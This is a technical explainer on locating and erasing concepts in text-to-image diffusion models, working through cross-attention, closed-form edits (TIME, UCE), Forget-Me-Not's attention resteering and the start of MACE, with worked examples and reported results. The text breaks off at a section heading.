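# Locating and erasing concepts in text-to-image models with cross-attention maps and causal tracing

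## How a prompt steers an image generator, and what an edit can change

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen person, object, artistic style or kind of content. Developers trained these models on mostly unfiltered captioned images from the web, so the models can imitate living artists, put real people into invented scenes and produce pornography. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites a catalogue of more than 1,800 artists whose styles such models can reproduce.

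The alternatives to erasure have known weaknesses. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *MACE* that retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaned data takes over 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. They also note that version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produces explicit images. Checking finished pictures with a filter takes little compute, but anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the filter. Erasure is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights.

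Locate-then-edit methods first look for the part of the network that produces the concept, then change only that part's parameters. We can see what this search could find by following one prompt through Stable Diffusion, the family of openly released models used in most early erasure experiments.

### From prompt to picture

Suppose the prompt is "a painting of a house by Van Gogh". A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pads the sequence to 77. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. This encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs so that matching images and texts have similar vectors. The encoder has twelve blocks, as Basu, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023).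 Each block contains a self-attention layer, which passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The vector for "Gogh" therefore contains some information about "Van" and "painting", and the padding vectors at the end contain some information about the whole prompt.

The picture starts as noise, and the noise is not in pixels. Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels that grid measures 64 × 64, with four numbers per cell. During training, the developers add a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of real images, and a denoising network,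 the U-Net, learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $c$. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Generation runs this in reverse. The sampler begins with a grid of pure Gaussian noise. In each round, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent. The sampler uses that prediction to estimate the clean latent, then moves from the current latent to a slightly less noisy one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeats this 50 times by default. The autoencoder's decoder runs once, at the end, to turn the finished latent into pixels.

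A plain sampler of this kind tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. In training they drop the conditioning information at random and put an empty symbol in its place, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. In sampling they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

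$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

*Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) gives the same rule with a scale $\gamma=1+w$. At $\gamma=0$ the prompt has no influence, at $\gamma=1$ the sampler uses the ordinary prompted estimate, and above 1 it also pushes away from the unprompted one. At Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, a cell with a prompted estimate of 0.2 and an unprompted estimate of 0.1 gets a guided value of 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.85. Guidance magnifies whatever difference the prompt makes, so it boosts a faint remnant of an erased concept by the same factor.

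### Where the text enters

Inside the U-Net are convolutional blocks, self-attention layers in which image positions exchange information, and cross-attention layers, where the prompt comes in. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how the cross-attention layers sit at several resolutions, so that the text acts on coarse layout and on finer detail. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of them. Each computes

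$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at that point in the U-Net, one vector per position, and $c$ for the prompt's token vectors. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the image features, while the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ act only on the text. Each image position compares its query with every token's key to get a score for each token. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a reasonable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The output at each position is the weighted average of the tokens' values.

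If the scaled scores at one position are 0, 1 and 3 for the three tokens "by", "Van" and "Gogh", the softmax gives them weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The position therefore receives mostly the value vector of "Gogh". A token's cross-attention map is its weights at all positions, laid out as an image.

An edit can change $W_K$, which affects how much weight a token gets and where in the image it gets it, or $W_V$, which affects what the token contributes once it has that weight. Neither matrix is applied to the noisy image, so for a given prompt the keys and values are the same in all 50 rounds. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) give this as their reason for editing these matrices in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

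### What a good erasure does, and how CLIP-Score measures it

Lu and colleagues set out three aims for erasing a concept. Efficacy means that a prompt containing the target phrase no longer produces the concept, while the image still looks natural. Generality means that synonyms don't produce it either, so after Van Gogh is erased, "the painter of The Starry Night" should not bring his style back. Specificity means that unrelated prompts produce what they did before, so a prompt for Monet should still produce Monet's style. Generality and specificity conflict because an edit broad enough to catch every rewording of a concept will usually also affect similar concepts.

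Many of the measurements use CLIP-Score, the similarity between an image and a text as computed by a CLIP model. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging image captions without human-written references, and found that it agreed with human judgement better than older metrics, though less so for news captions, which need background knowledge. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives the formula as $2.5\cdot\max(\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf v),0)$, where $\mathbf c$ and $\mathbf v$ are the CLIP vectors of the caption and image. Papers on image generators report figures near 31 for unedited Stable Diffusion, which are on a different scale, apparently 100 times the cosine.

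The CLIP score is a coarse measure. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) objects that CLIP compresses an image into a single vector, which leaves little information about any one region or attribute. CLIP also matches text with images roughly as a bag of words. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often fails to score the right caption above one that swaps the colours, a result that *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reproduces. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) reports that CLIP also handles negation and spatial relations poorly, and *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that the score is biased towards simple images over richly detailed ones. A low score between an edited model's output and "Van Gogh" could therefore mean that the style is gone or that the image is no longer coherent. A high score on everyday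 captions shows little more than that the broad subject is still present.

For this reason, papers usually add other measures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. LPIPS measures how different two images look, for instance the outputs of the original and edited models from the same prompt and starting noise. For objects, an image classifier can count how often the object still appears.

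### The models that recur

Most experiments on locating concepts used the models below. Stable Diffusion 1.4, from August 2022, also appears often and has the same architecture as version 1.5.

| Model | Released | Denoiser | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | October 2022 | U-Net | CLIP |
| OpenJourney | November 2022 | U-Net (v1.5, further trained on Midjourney images) | CLIP |
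| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | December 2022 | U-Net | OpenCLIP |
| DeepFloyd IF | April 2023 | several U-Nets, working on pixels | T5 |
| SD-XL | July 2023 | larger U-Net | CLIP and OpenCLIP |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | diffusion transformer | CLIP and T5 |

OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP. T5 is a Google language model trained only on text. Unlike the other models, FLUX passes text and image tokens through the same attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention layers.

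### An edit in one formula

The simplest way to change what a matrix does to a concept needs no training. Take one weight matrix $W$, say the value matrix of one cross-attention layer. Let $k_i$ be a token vector that goes into it and $v_i$ the output that the editor would like to get. (The letters come from the view of a weight matrix as a lookup table. They are not the keys and values of attention.) The new matrix $W'$ should send each $k_i$ close to $v_i$ and otherwise stay close to $W$:

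$$\min_{W'}\ \sum_i\lVert W'k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

The number $\lambda>0$ sets the price of departing from the old weights. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero:

$$\sum_i (W'k_i-v_i)k_i^\top+\lambda(W'-W)=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ gives $W'\left(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\right)=\lambda W+\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, and therefore

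$$W'=\left(\lambda W+\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists, since $\lambda I$ is positive definite and the other terms cannot cancel it. This closed-form edit therefore has exactly one best $W'$, which a computer finds in a fraction of a second.

Two dimensions are enough to see how it behaves. Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone. The target concept is $k=(1,0)$, and the editor wants it to come out as $v=(0,1)$. At $\lambda=1$ the formula gives

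$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the target lands at (0.5, 0.5), halfway. At $\lambda=0.1$ it lands at about (0.09, 0.91), nearly where the editor wanted it. But other concepts pass through the same matrix. A related one at (0.8, 0.6), which ought to stay put, moves to about (0.07, 1.33). One at (0, 1), orthogonal to the target, does not move at all.

For a single edited vector the formula simplifies in a way that explains this. The output for any other vector $x$ changes by

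$$W'x-Wx=\frac{k^\top x}{\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v-Wk)$$

The edit shifts the matrix's output for every input $x$ in the same direction, in proportion to the input's overlap with the target, $k^\top x$. Generality and specificity both depend on this factor. A synonym that overlaps with the target shifts as intended, but a neighbouring concept that should stay unchanged shifts by the same amount if its overlap is the same.

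The denominator also shows that $\lambda$ matters only relative to the squared length of the token vectors, which is 1 in the toy example and far larger in CLIP.

### TIME and UCE

Two methods from 2023 apply this edit to the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer, without first searching for a location. The first is TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), by Orgad and colleagues. It was designed to change a model's default assumptions, and the same algebra was later applied to erasure. The user supplies a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". For each source token, $k_i$ is the token's vector and $v_i$ is the old matrix's output for the same token in the destination prompt. TIME discards the vector for "blue", but the text encoder has already mixed the colour into the vector for "roses", so the edited model draws blue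 roses when a user asks for roses.

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 such pairs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, one edit at a time, each taking about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. They used CLIP to classify each image as closer to the source or the destination. On the edited prompt itself, 88% of images showed the new attribute, against 10.5% before. On related prompts ("a puppy" after an edit of "a dog"), 69% did. On neighbouring prompts, which the edit should not have affected, only 68% of images still showed the old attribute, down from 90%. Over the same edits, the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions fell from 31.24 to 30.88, and the FID improved from 12.67 to 12.10. These two general measures did not reveal the damage to roughly a fifth of the neighbouring images.

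Their tests of $\lambda$ support the remark about scale. On a small validation set, raising it from 0.1 to 100 lowered generality only from 67.8% to 62.5%. At 100,000, generality had fallen to 33.1% and specificity had risen from 65.4% to 74.5%. The same tests suggest that editing both the key and value matrices matters. Editing the value matrices alone gave 59.8% generality, eight points lower than editing both, though specificity was four points higher.

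With 82 edits made to one model at once, the requested changes still worked 89% of the time, but specificity dropped to 47%. In a separate experiment on gender stereotypes, an edit that made the model draw more female software developers also made it draw more female CEOs, the same effect as in the earlier example of the concept at (0.8, 0.6).

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, deals with this by adding a list of concepts to protect. Write $E$ for the concepts to edit and $P$ for the ones to preserve. The loss becomes

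$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W'k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert W'k_j-Wk_j\rVert^2$$

and the solution has the same shape as before, with the protected vectors in the place of $\lambda I$:

$$W'=\left(\sum_{i\in E}v_ik_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}Wk_jk_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{i\in E}k_ik_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}k_jk_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

If the only protected vectors are the coordinate axes, suitably scaled, the sum of their outer products is $\lambda I$ and UCE reduces to TIME. In practice, UCE protects those axes along with the listed concepts, because with a short list alone the second bracket could fail to be invertible. To erase an artist, UCE sets $v_i$ to the old matrix's output for a generic replacement concept such as "art", and to tone down nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt.

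In the toy example, suppose the related concept (0.8, 0.6) is added to the protected list, with $\lambda=0.1$ kept for the axes. It now moves only to about (0.66, 0.74), much closer to its original position than (0.07, 1.33), and the target still goes most of the way, to (0.19, 0.81). But the distortion has shifted to an unlisted concept at (0, 1), which the first edit left alone and which now moves to (0.84, 0.16). There is no room in two dimensions to avoid this, and much more, though still limited, room in 768.

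Gandikota and colleagues reached that limit when they erased $n$ artists' names while protecting the other $1000-n$. At 50 erasures, the CLIP-Score was 31.22, almost the same as the original model's 31.32, but an LPIPS distance of 0.22 shows that individual images had begun to change. The score was 30.08 at 100 erasures. At 500, it fell to 21.06 and the FID rose from about 14 to 72. At 1,000, the score was 16.79. They suggest that a generator needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. A simpler algebraic reason probably accounts for at least part of the decline. A matrix that must map a thousand different vectors to the single output for "art" has little capacity left to distinguish between prompts.

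UCE erased objects well even without a protected list. Across ten everyday classes, such as chain saws and French horns, a classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of the original model's images and in 2.6% after UCE erased it. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. With ESD-u, an earlier method that fine-tunes the U-Net outside its cross-attention layers, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 63.2%. UCE was less effective on nudity. It reduced the number of images that a nudity detector flagged by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, but it distorted ordinary pictures less. All these tests prompted the model with the concept's own name or a fixed set of prompts, and none involved someone trying to get the concept back.

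Researchers still use and extend closed-form editing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats closed-form edits as a separate class and includes EMCID, a successor that handles over 1,000 changes at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) starts from the UCE loss and solves for a new matrix whose entries are mostly zero. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline and notes that closed-form methods differ in how well they isolate the target from unrelated features.

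TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer because that is where the prompt enters the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this means changing 32 matrices across 16 layers. Although the prompt enters at all of these layers, the "Van Gogh" style may depend on only two or three of them. It may also take shape earlier, in the text encoder, or later, in parts of the U-Net that don't receive the text directly. Each matrix changed unnecessarily further alters every other concept that overlaps with the target. Orgad and colleagues left the role of the different components to future work, and the methods that search before they edit try to find which matrices need to change to remove one concept.

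## Cross-attention maps as evidence, and Forget-Me-Not

The U-Net computes a cross-attention map for every token each time it runs, so collecting the maps to see where a prompt acts takes almost no extra computation. Each cross-attention layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices and therefore its own maps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 16 layers with eight heads each produce 6,400 maps for a single token over 50 denoising steps, at resolutions from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8.

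### Reading the maps: DAAM

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, reduced this pile to one map per word. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), enlarges every map to the size of the finished picture and adds them all up. If $\tilde A_{t,\ell,h}^{[k]}$ is the enlarged map of word $k$ at step $t$, layer $\ell$ and head $h$, then

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,\ell,h}\tilde A_{t,\ell,h}^{[k]}[x,y]$$

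To get a hard outline, DAAM keeps the pixels whose value is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the map's maximum.

To check the outlines, Tang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 100 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and on another 100 captions with randomly swapped nouns. Two annotators outlined the objects in the pictures by hand. The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the hand-drawn outline divided by the total area they cover. With $\tau=0.4$, DAAM scored 64.8% on objects from COCO's 80 standard categories and 60.7% on all nouns. Marking the whole picture scores about 20%. Mask2Former, a network trained to outline those 80 categories, scored 84.0% on them. For words without a clear outline, such as "running", crowdworkers rated the maps on a five-point scale. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good",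 and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

So the maps do correspond to what is in the picture. Tang and colleagues also found that every range of steps and every layer resolution improved the outlines. But a layer that helps outline a zebra isn't necessarily the layer that makes it look like one. Adding up all the heads also hides any differences in what they do. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) therefore combines only some heads, selected using scores for how strongly each responds to a given visual concept.

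The maps of different words often overlap. In COCO captions, even unrelated words had an average intersection over union of 47.5%. Tang and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". When the two objects belonged to the same category, their maps overlapped by 46.7% and both objects appeared in 52% of pictures. For unlike pairs, such as a cake and a bus, the figures were 22.9% and 61%. An eraser that acts on the map of "giraffe" will therefore often affect positions that also attend to "zebra".

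### Swapping the maps: Prompt-to-Prompt

DAAM observes the cross-attention maps without changing them. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues had already intervened on the maps in Google's Imagen model in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). They generate two pictures in parallel from the same starting noise, one with the original prompt and one with an edited prompt. At each step, they replace the second run's maps with those from the first and multiply them by the value vectors of the edited prompt. When "lemon cake" becomes "pumpkin cake", the cake keeps its shape and position, and the lemons beside it turn into pumpkins. Without the swap, the same noise and the edited prompt produce a quite different composition.

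They can also multiply one token's map by a constant between −2 and 2, which makes a ball more or less fluffy or changes the amount of snow on a mountain. This result is more suggestive for concept erasure, because it shows that turning down a token's map weakens the token's contribution to the picture. He, Salakhutdinov and Kolter (2023), in *Localized Text-to-Image Generation For Free via Cross Attention Control*, use a similar intervention to place objects. They set the map of "cups" to zero outside a user-drawn box, which improved placement in every model they tried. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes cross-attention as a common mechanism for both editing and interpretation.

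### What a map leaves out

*A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a common summary: the map links a token to a region, and the value vector carries the meaning. An experiment by Tang and colleagues supports this. They held all the maps fixed at those for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and changed only the adjective. With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it turned wooden. Because the maps were fixed, the difference must have come through the value vectors.

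But the division isn't perfect. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and swapped in the old maps at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. A bicycle-shaped map evidently carries some of the concept by itself. They fixed this by swapping the maps only in the early steps, which determine the composition, and letting the new word form its own maps after that.

A token contributes its value vector multiplied by its weight, but the map shows only the weight. A token with a weight of 0.84 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.084. A token with a weight of 0.11 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.55, over six times as much, though its map looks far fainter. Suppose an edit of the kind UCE makes changes only the value matrix in the first cross-attention layer, so that "Gogh" gets the same value vector as "art". That layer's map of "Gogh" stays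 the same, because the value matrix isn't used to compute it, but the layer no longer adds the style.

A map also cannot show which parameters hold the concept. The attention weight on "Gogh" at one position depends on the layer's key and query matrices, on the text encoder that produced the token's vector, and on every earlier layer that shaped the image features. If the map in the ninth layer is bright, the decisive parameters could still be in any of these places.

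### Forget-Me-Not, step by step

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2023) used the cross-attention map as a training target. If a model draws Elon Musk by attending to the tokens of his name, training it to attend to them less should make it stop drawing him. In a University of Oregon report with the same title, the first author, Zhang (2023), explains that the strength of attention to a concept's tokens correlates with how clearly the concept appears, so attention can serve as the only training objective. Zhang leaves the text encoder alone because changing it would disturb the vectors of other concepts, and because his measure of forgetting relies on it.

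The user supplies a few images of the concept, real or generated, and a prompt that names it, such as "a photo of Elon Musk". The tokenizer shows which positions in the prompt belong to the name. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a reference image $x_0$, a random step number $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$.
2. Add noise to the image to match that step: $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that shrinks as $t$ grows.
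3. Run the U-Net once on $x_t$ with the prompt, and collect the maps $A_t$ from all 16 cross-attention layers.
4. From each map $a_t$, take the columns $n$ that belong to the concept's tokens, and compute the loss below.
5. Take one gradient step that lowers the loss.

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{a_t\in A_t}\lVert a_t^{[n]}\rVert^2$$

Zhang and colleagues call this attention resteering. The loop in their algorithm ends when the user judges that the model has forgotten the concept.

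Because the loss squares the attention weights, training concentrates on positions where the concept already dominates. If a token has weight $a$ at some position, the derivative of $a^2$ with respect to its score before the softmax is $2a^2(1-a)$, which is about 0.23 for a weight of 0.84 and 0.003 for a weight of 0.04. As written, the formula also sums over positions without averaging, so a 64 × 64 map contributes 64 times as many terms as an 8 × 8 map. The five layers at full resolution supply more than half of the terms, although they were not chosen for their importance to the concept.

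Forget-Me-Not locates only the position of the concept's tokens in the prompt, which the tokenizer provides directly. It doesn't search over layers and instead tunes every cross-attention layer. Zhang and colleagues say that the loss can be attached to any of these layers and that using all of them worked best for most concepts, but they give no figures by layer. The method is no more selective about layers than TIME or UCE, and it also changes the query matrices.

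The loss contains no noise-prediction error, so a model can lower it by producing worse pictures, as long as the image features stop responding to the concept's name. The loss also includes no list of concepts to protect. The rest of the model stays intact because training stops early and changes only the cross-attention layers.

### When the concept has no good name

Some concepts, such as the style of a single drawing, are hard to describe in a prompt. For these, Forget-Me-Not has an optional first stage called textual inversion. The user adds one or more invented tokens to the vocabulary, whose vectors start out random or copied from related words. Training then adjusts only those vectors until a prompt containing the new tokens reproduces the reference images. These tokens then replace the concept's name in the prompt, and the loss can target their positions.

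Zhang and colleagues report that inversion often helps even when the concept already has a name. Words like "Elon" and "apple" have several associations, and suppressing all of them distorts the picture. Vectors fitted to the reference images are narrower, and in the paper's examples, the model edited with them kept more of the original poses and details.

For "airplane", the result was reversed. With the same settings, targeting the ordinary word erased airplanes, while targeting the inverted tokens failed. Forget-Me-Not offers the untested guess that lowering attention to these particular vectors quickly breaks the model's ability to generate anything. This is consistent with the loss, since nothing in it stops training from damaging the image features. Whatever the cause, a drawback of the method is that a more exact description of the target can make the erasure worse, and the user can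 find this out only by trying.

### The reported results

Forget-Me-Not's headline figure of 35 training steps in about 30 seconds is the fast end of the range, with Elon Musk as the example, and it excludes the time inversion takes beforehand. The code's instructions, as copied on ecosyste.ms, are to tune the number of steps and the learning rate, because the best values can differ between concepts. Zhang and colleagues list this manual tuning as a limitation, along with the method's trouble identifying and forgetting abstract concepts.

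Forget-Me-Not introduces ConceptBench, an evaluation set of concepts taken from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. It has three groups: identities (people, franchises, animal breeds and brands), objects such as bananas and umbrellas, and styles such as Van Gogh, pixel art and neon. An earlier version in Zhang's report had six categories, including relations between things.

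Much of the evidence consists of sample pictures. After a joint erasure of Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, neither appeared, and pictures of Emma Watson and of "woman" looked much as before. Pictures of Bill Gates and of "man" changed slightly in pose and style, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that closely related concepts suffer more. They also used sample pictures to compare tuning only the cross-attention layers with tuning the whole U-Net, keeping everything but the number of steps the same. Both versions could erase a concept, but the whole U-Net broke down after fewer steps, and for broccoli it did so before the erasure was complete. This is a reason to keep the edit inside the cross-attention layers when training with this loss, but it doesn't show whether tuning a few of the 16 cross-attention layers would have been enough.

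In the version of *Forget-Me-Not* published at a workshop of the CVPR computer-vision conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare their method with two others at erasing the French horn. ESD also damaged pictures of violins. The other method replaces the target with a broader concept that the user picks. Given "instrument", it turned French horns into violins, because the model mostly draws a violin for "instrument". Forget-Me-Not removed the horn and left the violin recognisable. This shows how much the result can depend on the choice of replacement, but it is only one example, chosen by the team that designed Forget-Me-Not.

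### What the Memorization Score measures

The preprint's main metric is the Memorization Score, which uses textual inversion as a probe. For Elon Musk, for example, the procedure starts with a few images of him and finds the invented token that best reproduces them in the original model. It passes that token through the text encoder and measures the cosine between the result and the encoding of the words "Elon Musk". It then repeats these steps with the edited model. If the cosine is lower for the edited model, that model now connects the images with a different place in the space of text vectors. Zhang and colleagues average five runs because inversion gives slightly different results each time.

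The workshop version prints these scores beside CLIP scores, here as plain cosines without the factor of 100. The table sorts the concepts by how far their Memorization Score fell:

| Concept | Memorization Score before | after | Fall in Memorization Score | Fall in CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.041 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 | 0.009 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 | 0.007 |
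| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 | 0.023 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 | 0.002 |
| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

Every score falls, and Van Gogh's falls the most, but it's hard to say how much forgetting each drop represents. Apples score 0.696 in the untouched model, which is lower than Elon Musk's 0.848 after erasure, so no fixed level on this scale means "forgotten". The table also doesn't give the score for a different man, which would show how far 0.848 is from forgetting Musk completely. Forgetting is most doubtful for the zebra, whose Memorization Score drops by 0.073 while its CLIP score hardly changes. This could mean that the edited model still draws something very like a zebra.

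A deeper problem is that the Memorization Score doesn't measure whether the edited model can still generate the concept. Zhang and colleagues reject a simpler remedy, deleting the concept's tokens from the vocabulary, because a user could recover the concept by textual inversion, which they take to mean that the model hasn't forgotten it. The score also relies on textual inversion of the edited model, but it records only where the recovered vector lies, not whether that vector produces Elon Musk's face. A model that could still draw his face perfectly from an invented token would score lower as long as the token's vector had moved away from his name. A lower score therefore shows that the name is less closely tied to the face, which isn't enough to show forgetting by the standard Zhang and colleagues apply to deleted tokens.

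That is close to the preprint's definition of forgetting as disentangling a concept's prompts from its visual content. This aim is reasonable if the goal is to stop ordinary prompts from producing a celebrity, but it is weak against a determined user.

### What fills the gap

Unlike TIME and UCE, attention resteering doesn't specify what the edited model should produce instead of the target. This matters because the softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1, so any weight that training takes from the target goes to other tokens. In the earlier example, "by", "Van" and "Gogh" had weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If training pushes the score of "Gogh" far down, the weights of "by" and "Van" rise to 0.27 and 0.73. In a real prompt, where training suppresses both halves of the name, their weight moves to the rest of the 77 tokens, and the loss doesn't determine which of them receive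 it or what their value vectors contain.

Some of those tokens still carry the concept. In the workshop version, Zhang and colleagues set the attention to "Elon Musk" to zero during generation, without any training. The prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" then produced a different person, but still a middle-aged man. They call this the model's "natural fallback" and attribute it to self-attention in the text encoder. Since CLIP's encoder passes information only forward, what is left of the concept must be in the tokens after the name, which are the end-of-text token and the padding. The code has a setting that adds the end-of-text token to the loss, which would cover part of what is left.

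The fallback can be tame or surprising. Zhang and colleagues show that after an erasure using pictures of the fruit, "apple" produced a fruit resembling an orange in one sample and the Apple company's logo in another. Erasing Van Gogh or Picasso produced a new painting style. They also trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to forget "naked", using eight pictures generated by the model itself. Of the four results they show, two have clothed people, one has no person, and one has a group of smiling women in place of a naked man.

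Zhang and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the model goes back to what it learned in training and the user doesn't have to choose a replacement. They also use it for what they call concept correction. Once the model has forgotten Daniel Craig, "James Bond" produces images of the other actors, and "a photo of mango", which used to produce dogs (apparently because Mango is a popular name for pets), produces the fruit. For safety, though, it is a drawback, because the second most likely reading of a prompt may be just as unwelcome as the first, and a low loss doesn't rule this out.

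The workshop version adds a second loss that does supply a target. For each generated picture $x_0$ of the concept, the same model makes a partner $\tilde x_0$ with the attention to the concept set to zero. Training adds noise to $x_0$, estimates the clean picture from the network's noise prediction, and penalises the squared distance from the partner:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{vis}}=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat x_0,\tilde x_0)$$

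The two pictures share most of their layout, so they differ mainly in the concept, and training concentrates on that difference. Users can apply either loss or both. The partner picture is still affected by whatever information the later tokens carry, so if traces of Musk remain in the padding, this loss trains the model to keep them.

The original loss is imprecise in a more basic way, since it penalises attention to the name at every position, including the sky behind the person's head. The instructions for the code suggest isolating the pixels of the face and using only the attention there. In 2024, MACE built this into its loss with image masks, and also dealt with the traces a concept leaves in the words around it.

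## MACE, which adds image masks and the words around the concept

When Zhang and colleagues set the attention to "Elon Musk" to zero, the model still drew a middle-aged man, because the tokens after the name carry part of its meaning. Lu and colleagues call what these other tokens hold "residual information", and their method, MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), starts from this problem. To show how much information remains, they encode a prompt containing the word "puppy" as usual, then replace the vector of "puppy" with that of the last end-of-text token, so the word's own vector never reaches the U-Net. Stable Diffusion still draws a puppy, and the cross-attention maps of the remaining words show its outline. Their appendix reports the same result for a cat on a beach, a horse on a plain, a car on a street and a ship on a lake.

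### What the other tokens carry

The puppy test doesn't fully separate the word from its neighbours, because the vector that replaces "puppy" also carries the prompt's meaning. The first versions of Stable Diffusion pad prompts with repeated end-of-text tokens. For a short prompt such as "a photo of a puppy", 71 of the 77 vectors come from these tokens.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, ran a cleaner test by setting vectors to zero. They used the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses anyway. The glasses remained when they zeroed only the vector of "glasses" or only all the end-of-text vectors, so either source was enough to produce them. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed other things in the picture as well.

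Two other experiments suggest that the end-of-text token carries more information than the words do. *Padding Tone* (2025) masks every token except this one and compares the pictures with those from the full prompt. The average CLIP score drops only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SD-XL. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) replaces either the words or the end-of-text token with zeros or random noise. The pictures match the prompt clearly better when the end-of-text token is kept.

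Researchers agree less about the padding after it. *Prompt-Softbox-Prompt* (2024) finds no textual meaning in the padding vectors, but Li and colleagues filled all the word positions with a single, randomly chosen end-of-text vector and still got pictures with similar content. *STEDiff* (2026) finds that the similarity between the first end-of-text vector and the ones after it falls much faster for complex prompts than for simple ones, so whether the padding carries meaning may depend partly on the prompt.

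Li and colleagues also found that the end-of-text vectors are highly redundant. Across 100 generated images, they could rebuild all of these vectors from about eight independent directions and get almost the same pictures. This helps a linear edit, because correcting 70 near-copies uses little more of a matrix's capacity than correcting a handful of different vectors.

### Correcting the words around the name

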